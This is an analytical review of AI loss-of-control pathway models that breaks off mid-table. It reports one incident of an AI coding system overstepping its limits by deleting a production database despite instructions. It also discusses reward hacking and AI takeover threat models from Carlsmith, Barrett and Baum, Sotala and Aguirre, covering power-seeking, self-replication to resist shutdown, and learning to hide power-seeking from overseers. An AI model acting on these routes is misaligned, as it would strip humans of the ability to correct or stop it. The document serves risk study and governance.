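# System attributes that drive loss-of-control risk in AI pathway models

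## What pathway models are and which attributes they track

In AI risk research, loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or stop an AI system. A pathway model describes, step by step, how this could happen and what harm could follow. Some pathway models assign a probability to every step, while others only show which step leads to which. Attributes are the features of a system or its deployment that these models treat as variables. Seven come up often: autonomy, generality, operating speed, the number of copies running in parallel, the ability to self-replicate, opacity, and access to resources.

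The worry that humans could lose control of AI goes back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and recent gains in AI capabilities have revived it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the science by an international group of experts, describes a divided field. Some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Researchers can't settle this disagreement by counting past cases. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which sets out research priorities for AI safety, describes loss-of-control assessment as still "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". For risks that have not yet occurred, it recommends structured techniques like those engineers use in nuclear safety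 and flight control, and pathway models are a technique of this kind.

### What counts as losing control

Published definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be permanent. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no condition about recovery. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", a phrase the Singapore AI Safety Institute still uses.

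Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions using a real event in which a coding system wiped an entire production database, although its instructions explicitly ruled out any changes. The event arguably meets the EU definition, because the users could not reliably direct the system. It falls outside the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control without much trouble. Stix and colleagues also noted that the report's 2025 wording did not make clear whether it covered a system that people could bring back under control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition includes this case by specifying that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Even the stricter definition therefore does not require the loss to be permanent.

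Whether a loss of control is hard to reverse or impossible to reverse matters in practice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out what to do once a system is already operating outside human control, starting with containment. Such a plan helps only if recovery is still possible.

Some definitions depend on whether people can still control the system, rather than on whether the loss is permanent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control by whether the human operator can still prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. It compares this to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where systems behaved in ways that operators could not correct in real time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* covers situations in which human oversight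 fails to adequately constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". That wording makes autonomy and generality necessary by definition, so it excludes a narrow trading program that nobody could stop, however much damage the program did.

Older literature mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either has or has not crossed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from openly available information, treats it as a matter of degree, and its scale starts low enough that a chatbot getting around a guardrail technically counts. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether loss of control has already happened is probably about where on such a scale the term should start to apply.

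The other dispute is about whether giving control away counts as losing it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute explicitly includes passively ceding control, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its main analysis to systems that actively undermine control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize the literature for discussing loss of control without first establishing what control is. They define being in control as being able to choose goals that one could realistically reach, and then to reach them reliably. This excludes winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably, and outcomes such as sunrise that would happen without any action.

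On their account, being in control requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs their plans, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. A thermostat attached to a heater that is too weak for the building, for example, detects the cold but cannot keep the building warm. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

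Under this definition, a company that cedes a task to an AI system and still reliably gets the result it wants has not lost control, even if nobody supervises the system closely. The company has lost control if it can no longer get that result or decide what result it wants, even if no AI system has gained control. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts overwhelmed by fake evidence that people have made with AI. The definition is so broad that it does little to distinguish an overloaded court from an AI takeover, and by their own account, loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. They address this by insisting that one always specify who has lost control and at what level.

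### Hazards, events and gates

Pathway models use vocabulary from general risk management. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which shares its first author with the later *Reframing*, lists the standard terms. A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A hazard is a potential source of harm. An event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is an outcome of the event that affects what people care about. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the event is the release of a weapon agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

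Chin concedes that the line between a hazard and other risk sources is partly a matter of judgement. He treats capabilities as hazards because they have more than one use and lead to harm only if something else also happens. For example, the biological knowledge that could help an attacker also helps medical research. He prefers the term "risk pathway modeling" to the more common "threat modeling" because the latter suggests an attacker, which a loss of control may not involve.

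Real pathways have several conditions that must occur together and several routes to the same outcome, which a single chain of hazard, event and consequence can't show. Engineers show them with a fault tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its handbook on the method in 1981, after the accident at Three Mile Island. NASA's use of it began to grow after the loss of the Challenger shuttle, according to the agency's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). The analyst puts the unwanted outcome, or top event, at the top and works downwards, asking at each level what would have to happen to cause the event above.

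Logic gates connect the levels. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if all the lower events do, while an OR gate means one of them is enough. For example, an AND gate represents a house fire that spreads because a pan ignites and the smoke alarm fails, and an OR gate represents a fire that could start from either a pan or a faulty socket. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* also covers rarer gates, including one whose lower events must all happen in a fixed order.

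*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early fault tree for AI. Its top event is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, defined as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible through repeated self-improvement, people build a first system capable of that, containment fails, human attempts to give the system safe goals fail, the system does not arrive at safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. If any condition is missing, either there is no takeoff or the resulting system causes no catastrophe.

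Loss of control is an intermediate event in this tree, not the top event, because Barrett and Baum assume that humanity's losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. They call this assumption contestable. They put no probabilities on the six conditions because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain, so the tree shows which combinations would be enough for catastrophe but not how likely any of them is. They also acknowledge that AI could do great harm in scenarios outside the model. The six conditions are therefore necessary for one kind of catastrophe, but the tree cannot show that they are necessary for every kind.

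### The seven attributes

Suppose a small firm has an AI agent pay its invoices. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts over many steps without human direction or approval. Here, the agent reads each invoice, checks it against the order and sends the money without anyone signing off. *Generality* is the breadth of tasks and domains in which a system is competent. An agent that can match invoices to orders, negotiate with suppliers, draft contracts and repair the accounting software is much more general than one that can only match invoices. *Operating speed* is how fast the system acts, and it matters mostly in relation to how quickly people can correct it. The agent might make four hundred payments before the bookkeeper opens the first bank statement.

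*Parallel copies are* instances of one model running at the same time, whoever started them. If the firm runs an agent in each of its twenty branches, all twenty may share the same flaw. *Self-replication* means that a system starts more running copies of itself without human help. In this example, one agent would have to rent a server and start a twenty-first copy. *Opacity* is how much of what a system does, and why, people cannot see or understand. For example, the bookkeeper may see that the money has gone but not why the agent sent it.

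*Access to resources* covers the money, computing power, accounts and tools that a system can use. Stix and colleagues divide this into affordances, the resources and opportunities in the environment through which a system can act, and permissions, its authorisations to use them. The firm's bank account is an affordance, and a rule that the agent may pay up to £500 is a permission.

Only some of these attributes belong to the model itself. Generality mostly does, but the number of copies depends on whoever runs them, and opacity depends as much on the observer's tools and training as on the system. Autonomy requires both an agent that can carry on unaided and someone who lets it. The attributes also affect different parts of human control. Chin and colleagues list too little reaction time, too many small disturbances at once and failed sensing among the ways control breaks down. Speed could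 cause the first, parallel copies the second and opacity the third, even if the system has no goals of its own.

A system's propensities, or what it tends to do, are a separate matter. The propensity researchers discuss most is misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The invoice agent could be fast, general and autonomous and still pay every bill correctly for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise states that the capabilities to undermine control are not sufficient for loss of control, because a system must also have a propensity to use them that way.

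Other sources mix attributes with propensities. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the full EU definition, which lists misalignment, deception and self-replication together as things from which the risk may emerge. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes seven warning signs, nearly all of them behaviours, such as scheming, deception and self-preservation. An analyst who tracked only those signs would learn little about how fast a system is or how many copies are running. Keeping attributes and propensities apart is also useful in practice, because a firm can immediately cap or slow its agent's payments without knowing what the agent is pursuing, which is much harder to find out.

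### A test for necessity

An attribute is necessary to a pathway if removing it blocks the pathway. It is aggravating if removing it makes the pathway less likely, slower or less harmful without blocking it. The following calculation illustrates the difference, using invented numbers for the invoice agent.

Say the probability that the firm deploys the agent autonomously, with no approval of payments, is 0.5. Given autonomy, the probability of a harmful action, in this case a run of payments to the wrong accounts, is 0.1. Given that action, the probability that the human response fails is 0.2 if the agent works at human pace and 0.6 if it works at machine pace. All three things have to happen, so an AND gate joins them and the probabilities multiply:

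- at human pace, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01
- at machine pace, 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03

Machine pace triples the probability, but slowing the agent down still leaves it at 0.01, so speed is an aggravating attribute. Autonomy is a necessary attribute, because without it the first factor is 0, which makes the whole product 0.

The firm could also lose control of its payments without any AI autonomy. In this second pathway, the owner makes every payment by hand but relies on an AI tool that only answers questions, and the last employee who could have spotted a wrong answer has left. The probability of this pathway is also 0.01 in this example. Either pathway is enough to cause the outcome, so an OR gate joins them. If they are independent, their combined probability is close to their sum.

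| | Pathway through autonomy | Pathway without autonomy | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy possible, human pace | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.02 |
| Autonomy possible, machine pace | 0.03 | 0.01 | about 0.04 |
| No autonomy | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Autonomy is now necessary to one pathway but not to the outcome. Removing it is still well worth doing, since at machine pace this eliminates about three quarters of the risk, but it can no longer reduce the risk to zero. In fault-tree terms, an attribute is necessary to the outcome only if it appears in every minimal combination of conditions that would produce the top event. Any newly identified pathway may lack it, so a claim that an attribute is necessary to loss of control in general is much harder to defend than a claim about one scenario.

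The labels also depend on the other numbers in the model. If the bookkeeper never failed at human pace, so that 0.2 became 0, slowing the agent down would block the first pathway, and speed would be necessary to it. Most attributes come in degrees, so "removing" one means reducing it below a level the modeller chooses. For autonomy, that might mean requiring human approval for each payment or for each day's batch, and the two choices could lead to different labels.

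An attribute can be necessary for one pathway without being necessary for the outcome. When a model in the following cases treats an attribute as necessary, it therefore matters which pathways the modeller included and whether another pathway could lead to the same outcome without that attribute.

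## Carlsmith's three joint conditions for an AI takeover

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of each step on a single pathway from building advanced AI to an existential catastrophe. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. On his pathway, people deploy AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, and almost all of humanity eventually loses power permanently.

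Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks people can contain other failures more easily. In one of his examples, an AI system that runs an electrical grid is supposed to supply two towns, but its objectives are slightly wrong, so in certain storms it supplies only one. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to get more computers or resist removal, so the engineers can still take it off the grid.

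### Capability, planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith calls the systems on this pathway APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) because they have three properties at once. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, based on a model of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

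AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A thermostat doesn't plan. Writing out a business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, since the model may not be choosing its words to promote any objective.

The case for expecting a takeover needs all three properties. Without strategic awareness, the grid system could not work out that extra computing power would help it favour one town. Without planning, a system might describe in detail how people seize power but never act on it. A system with strategic awareness and planning but no advanced capability might try to gain power, though people could probably stop it.

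A system with all three properties would seek power only if it were also misaligned. Carlsmith links misalignment to power-seeking through a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. It holds that if a system plans with strategic awareness in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. This is because power helps with almost any objective. A theorem-proving system and a share-trading system would both do better if they stayed switched on, kept their objectives intact and acquired more computers. Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false for some kinds of system.

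Carlsmith's definition includes neither autonomy nor generality. Planning is close to autonomy, but a system that can only answer questions may still plan, even if a person decides what to do with every answer. Carlsmith thinks specialized systems are safer on the whole, but argues that they could be dangerous too. A system that is very good at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one skilled only in science could design a virus. His argument still seems to require broad knowledge, though not broad competence, because a system with strategic awareness needs to know a lot about the world to understand what power would do for it.

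Carlsmith deliberately sets a low threshold for advanced capability, so it includes some systems that might not pose much of a threat even in large numbers. He has never come across a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists.

### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

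| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
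| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on other investigations at Open Philanthropy. For premise 2, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be very useful for the work people want AI to do. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. Such a collection could still be an APS system. For example, a company could automate a chief executive's job by having one system generate plans, another predict their effect on earnings and a third check whether they are legal. None of the three is trying to maximise the company's earnings, but the combination plans with strategic awareness and so qualifies.

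Premise 3 is about alignment, which Carlsmith thinks could be hard for two main reasons. First, developers often train a system on a proxy, a measure that usually matches what they want but sometimes doesn't. For example, one AI system was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Second, a system can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is exactly right. A system trained on mazes whose exits all have a green arrow may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the wrong place in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith gives the premise a probability of only 40% because a system only has to avoid unintended power-seeking in the situations it actually meets, and developers may be able to limit those.

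Developers choose a system's architecture and training process, but the result is still largely a black box, so they can't check its objectives directly. On Carlsmith's account, this opacity aggravates the problem, but he doesn't think eliminating it would solve the problem, because people might still be unable to predict an agent far more sophisticated than themselves even if they understood its mechanism.

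Premise 4 requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to come first and serve as warnings, and companies would have strong reasons to avoid a disaster of this size. He still gives the premise 65%, because premises 2 and 3 already describe a world in which dangerous systems are tempting to use, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. He gives 40% to premise 5 because that much damage is still very far from the end of human power, though he thinks a world that had reached that point would be in serious trouble. He admits he hasn't thought much about premise 6, which would be false if, for example, the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future.

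The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all the premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual premises.

None of these numbers is stable. When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, describes analyses in this philosophical tradition as difficult to use directly for setting risk thresholds or prioritising mitigations, and this wide range illustrates the difficulty. The structure of the chain is more useful than the total, because all six premises are necessary and halving the probability of any one halves the product.

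### Where speed, copies and resources enter

Operating speed, parallel copies, self-replication and access to resources matter mostly at premise 5, where a power-seeking system has to gain power and keep it. More computing power would let a system run faster or run many copies of itself. Those copies may be able to share information and coordinate much better than groups of people can. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be hard to eradicate. Carlsmith imagines a case in which people could eradicate it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Money, automated factories and human helpers would give a system more ways to act.

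A power-seeking system would try to get resources, and those resources would help it get more. This could become a feedback loop, but Carlsmith also lists obstacles. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, some kinds of science need laboratories and staff, and large installations are hard to hide. Rival AI systems, including aligned ones, might also get in the way.

Speed can also lead to more autonomy, possibly before any system has sought power. As AI systems get faster, the people who check their work slow them down more, which gives companies a reason to remove those people from the process. Operating speed is different from the speed of take-off, the transition to much more powerful AI. Carlsmith thinks a fast take-off would leave less time to learn from failures, but he doesn't assume that take-off will be fast.

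None of the four attributes is part of the definition of an APS system, and a system that lacks one of them usually has other ways to gain power. For example, a system that can't copy itself might still steal money or persuade officials. Access to resources is harder to classify, because a system might manage without money, but one with no computers, no accounts and nobody to talk to could not disempower anyone. Premise 5 therefore probably requires some access to resources, but not to any particular resource.

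### Models with more branches

A short reference entry, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, classifies Carlsmith's argument as conjunctive, meaning that AND gates join all its conditions. Disaster therefore can't be more likely than the least likely condition. A disjunctive model uses OR gates instead, so disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. The entry calls both types simplifications.

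Barrett and Baum's fault tree has six top conditions that must all hold, as in Carlsmith's chain, but several of them can be met in more than one way. One condition is that people build the first self-improving system, or "seed AI". An OR gate joins three kinds of seed AI, so any one of them is enough: a program with human-level general intelligence, a computer emulation of a whole human brain, or what Barrett and Baum call a self-improvement specialist, which is worse than humans at most things but has a talent for coding and AI research. The first two are general systems but the specialist is not, so generality is optional at this step. It is still necessary later on, because the tree ends with a superintelligence that surpasses humans in all respects.

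Hardware and speed appear in the same tree as alternative routes to superintelligence. An AI could take off because it has plenty of hardware, develops faster hardware or develops better software, and each could happen quickly or slowly. No single route is necessary if the others remain open.

Barrett and Baum describe containment failure in their tree in two ways, one implying an OR gate and the other an AND gate. They first write that containment fails if limits on take-off fail *or* if people fail to contain the resulting superintelligence. They then restate this as requiring that an AI takes off *and* that nothing contains it afterwards. Only the AND version fits their definition of containment as anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an advantage to dominate the world completely. If either safeguard works, the AI doesn't gain that advantage.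 An analyst who used the OR version would overstate the risk and see no benefit in a second safeguard.

Carlsmith's chain requires neither repeated self-improvement nor a single dominant AI. Many systems of similar ability could together disempower humans, much as humans have disempowered chimpanzees although no one person rules the world. This makes his chain broader than Barrett and Baum's tree, but it is also narrower in that it covers only scenarios where misaligned AI seeks power.

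The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built a model in which this last condition is optional. The model covers high-level machine intelligence, which is roughly AI at or above human level across most work. In one part of the model, catastrophe follows if the leading AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage and is misaligned, where "project" includes the people who direct the AI. The project might pursue this advantage because the AI seeks influence, or because the AI faithfully follows people who tell it to take over. In the second case only the people are misaligned, but the result could be just as bad. Carlsmith explicitly excludes such cases from his estimate. Whether they count as loss of control depends on whose control is meant, since only the people running the project would keep it.

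In the MTAIR model, faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to correct a misbehaving AI and can widen the leading project's advantage over its rivals. The model also includes pathways in which nobody takes over. Its developers acknowledge that the model's logic is more binary than they think is justified, and that it leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) went further and changed the outcome as well as the routes to it. It argued that focusing only on AI that could dominate the world may be unwise, because an AI could cause a catastrophe with much less capability. Sotala calls this lower level a major strategic advantage. His *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) gives the example of an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions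 of people. The AI might not want to take over the world, and might only be trying to protect itself against more powerful AI systems. Such an attack would not by itself satisfy Carlsmith's premise 5.

With a lower threshold, fewer attributes are necessary. Sotala considers dangerous capabilities that could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence, and he covers several ways an AI could acquire autonomy. The routes can also combine. Sotala pointed out in an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), that an AI which had gradually gained a lot of power through the economy might later find a way to become much more powerful still. Simply adding up the probabilities of the routes would therefore count some futures twice.

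Carlsmith's own three properties are also necessary to one pathway but not to the outcome once the extra percentage point or two is included. He adds it partly because systems lacking one or more of them might seek power too. Strategic awareness, for example, then has the same role as autonomy in the invoice example.

### Does multiplying the premises bias the estimate?

Some critics argue that estimates like Carlsmith's come out too low because they multiply so many probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has called this the "multiple stage fallacy". The multiplication is exact if the conditional probabilities are right, but the critics worry that people are bad at estimating them.

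One difficulty is fully imagining that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5 should describe a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and someone who judges it from today's world may set it too low. Raising premise 4 to 80% and premise 5 to 60%, with the rest unchanged, gives a total probability of about 9.5%, nearly double the original figure.

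People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each additional premise lowers the overall probability. If someone gives 90% to each of six premises that all deserve 98%, the product is about 53% when it should be about 89%.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He also reworded it in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and put the probability of that at about 95%. These checks are weak evidence, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across the versions and concedes that he was already used to thinking about the original six premises. A better test would be to give each version to different people who hadn't seen the others.

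Critics also point out that the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false. Carlsmith accepts this and describes estimates based on his premises as lower bounds for catastrophe from power-seeking AI. This problem matters more than the other two for deciding which attributes are necessary. Bad estimates change only the size of the product, but if the premises omit a pathway, catastrophe can happen without some of the attributes they treat as necessary.

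### Does power-seeking follow from planning?

The other main dispute is about instrumental convergence. The objection is that people plan and understand power, but most don't try to take over anything. Carlsmith answers that this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Most people have roughly the same abilities as those around them, and laws and moral commitments hold them back. Most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company. An AI system that could gain power as easily might do so too.

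Another version of the objection is that humans seek power because evolution often rewarded it, and that AI systems won't share this history. This partly misses Carlsmith's point, because his argument rests on the usefulness of power and not on a comparison with humans. He also offers a small piece of evidence from AI, an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and later to lock the ramp away before the seekers could use it. This shows that agents can learn to control resources without any direct reward for doing so. It is little evidence of whether training can prevent such behaviour, since the experimenters weren't trying to discourage it.

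The strongest form of the objection is that developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they can see, so a system might come to plan towards a bad objective without ever considering plans that involve gaining power. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible but doubts it, because the system would have to keep overlooking something that would help it, despite understanding the world well enough to notice. Penalties could also teach it to avoid only the power-seeking that people detect. Giving systems short-term objectives might help, since gaining power often takes time to become useful, but companies and governments will also want AI for long-term projects.

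He says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. Many AI systems may "plan" in a weak sense, but the prediction that they will seek power requires planning in a much stronger sense. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists capability, misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims, so that a reader can accept the first two and still doubt the third.

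## Aguirre's case against combining autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Carlsmith's definition leaves out the first two. Aguirre wants governments to keep companies from building systems with all three attributes until people can reliably control them. He thinks AI that lacks at least one of the three could still provide almost everything people want from the technology.

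### The three properties

Aguirre defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as broad scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. Since he wants to regulate systems by these properties, he sets a threshold at which a system counts as "strong" in each.

| Property | A system is strong in it if | Examples | Counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | it can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or people can easily adapt it to do so | self-driving vehicles, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
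| Generality | it has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles, image generators |
| Intelligence | it matches human experts on the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

GPT-4 and o3 are OpenAI language models, AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and MuZero learns to play games. MuZero's generality is debatable because its developer, DeepMind, trained a separate network for each game.

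A bot that bids in auctions has only autonomy, a small language model has only generality, and AlphaGo has only intelligence. A personal assistant that can handle many kinds of errand but isn't very clever combines autonomy with generality. An expert system that answers questions on any subject but takes no action combines generality with intelligence. When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, he thought only humans combined all three.

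Aguirre singles out this combination because a system that lacks any one of the three properties is limited in some way. If it isn't autonomous, a person still has to act on its output. If it isn't general, people know what sort of thing it will do, even when they can't predict the result. A chess program may play a move nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. If it isn't very intelligent, people can usually outthink it. A system with all three properties has none of these limits and can replace people entirely.

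Aguirre describes two ways such systems could end up in control. They could take control because power helps with almost any goal, which is much the same reason Carlsmith gives. People could also hand control over to them. A chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions has to do the same, and will find that the system's advice is consistently good. Eventually the executive may do little more than click to approve it.

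Aguirre concedes that autonomous, general AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, since society already manages many clever and independent people. He worries that AI wouldn't stay at that level, because competition would push developers further and the systems could help improve themselves. So even on his account, combining the three attributes isn't sufficient for loss of control, which also depends on how far the system's intelligence exceeds that of the people in charge.

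The three properties are hard to separate in practice. Aguirre notes that a system must get each step of a 20-step task right about 97% of the time to complete the whole task correctly in half of its attempts (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). At 99.5% per step, it succeeds in about 90% of attempts. Greater competence can therefore make long unsupervised work practical, even if nobody set out to build a more autonomous system.

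### Rules for systems with all three

Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers and operators of systems with all three properties, meaning they would be liable for any harm without proof of fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system could be held liable and would have to divide the cost among themselves. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

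A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it uses little computing power, or that it is guaranteed to be controllable. Aguirre calls these exemptions safe harbours. To claim most of them, the developer would give an agency or an accredited auditor a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

Regulation would depend on how many of the three properties are strong in a system. A system with none would face no special requirements, and a system with one might need a safety case before release. With two, the developer would have to register before training, then submit a safety case and independent audits before release. With all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began. For these systems, the safety case would have to guarantee, among other things,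 that the system is controllable and has a kill switch nobody can remove.

Above these tiers, Aguirre proposes a ban on any model that uses more than 10²⁷ computing operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in operation. The ban would stand until countries agreed to lift it. The second limit restricts operating speed only crudely. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text at human speed, so the limit would allow at least ten thousand times that. A reasoning model such as o3 may need about 10²⁰, the entire allowance, to match human speed. He concedes that better algorithms could force governments to lower the limits. Because the limit on operation applies to each connected system, it also wouldn't stop a company from running many separate copies.

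### Speed and the direction of control

Aguirre's later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025), gives more weight to speed. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of everyone else in a growing company. If this executive takes a day to decide something, the staff do 50 working days, or ten weeks, of work in the meantime, by which time the problem may no longer exist.

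Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not keep this control over superintelligence. A system that opposed them would be faster and better at strategy, and even if it were perfectly aligned, the differences in speed and complexity would make their control impossible or meaningless. Competition between developers and the savings from delegating to AI would also weaken any safeguards.

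The title *Control Inversion* refers to AI coming to control its human controllers, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* summarises the idea. A tool gives power to the person using it, but *Control Inversion* predicts that AI will increasingly absorb power as it becomes more intelligent, general and "especially autonomous". Whoever won the race to build superintelligence would also lose power to it. Jack Clark (2025), in his AI research newsletter *Import AI 435*, takes the warning to be that humanity could survive and still unwittingly disempower itself.

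The slow executive illustrates well why people might not follow what a fast system does, but it doesn't show that they would lose all five abilities. For example, cutting the power doesn't require understanding the system's last ten weeks of work. Aguirre answers this in the earlier essay by arguing that people could no more switch off AI systems running much of the economy than they could the internet or the oil companies. But this argument is about dependence, and people could come to depend on a slow system too.

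His more formal argument is weaker. The essay appeals to requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues also use, but states it roughly as the rule that a controller needs as many "knobs and dials" as the controlled system has degrees of freedom. A thermostat has very few, yet it controls the temperature of a room full of moving molecules because it only has to counter what disturbs the temperature. Enforcing a few firm limits might therefore require matching much less of a system's complexity than Aguirre suggests. He leaves some room for this, since he allows in both works that developers might one day build systems with mathematically proven limits. He also admits that existing results on uncontrollability are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics.

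### Intelligence without agency

If autonomy is necessary to this pathway, a system could be highly intelligent and general without threatening human control, as long as it didn't act autonomously. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data. The other part uses those theories to answer questions and attaches a probability to each answer.

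The Scientist AI proposal goes further than Aguirre's idea of a passive system, which only has to be very limited in its ability to act without people. A passive system could still have an objective and choose answers that promote it, for example by exaggerating a danger so that someone gives it more computing power. Scientist AI is supposed to have no such objective. If developers could build it and confirm this, they would have good evidence that intelligence and generality alone don't lead to a takeover. However, the proposal was an untested research plan, and training for accurate prediction doesn't obviously rule out hidden goals.

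Bengio and co-authors also suggest using Scientist AI to supervise ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and the agent would have to stop if the estimate was too high. This could make agents safer, but agentic systems would still be in use, even though Scientist AI itself is not an agent.

### Levels of autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They sort systems by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls.

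| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how it runs |
| Router | Which of the available paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
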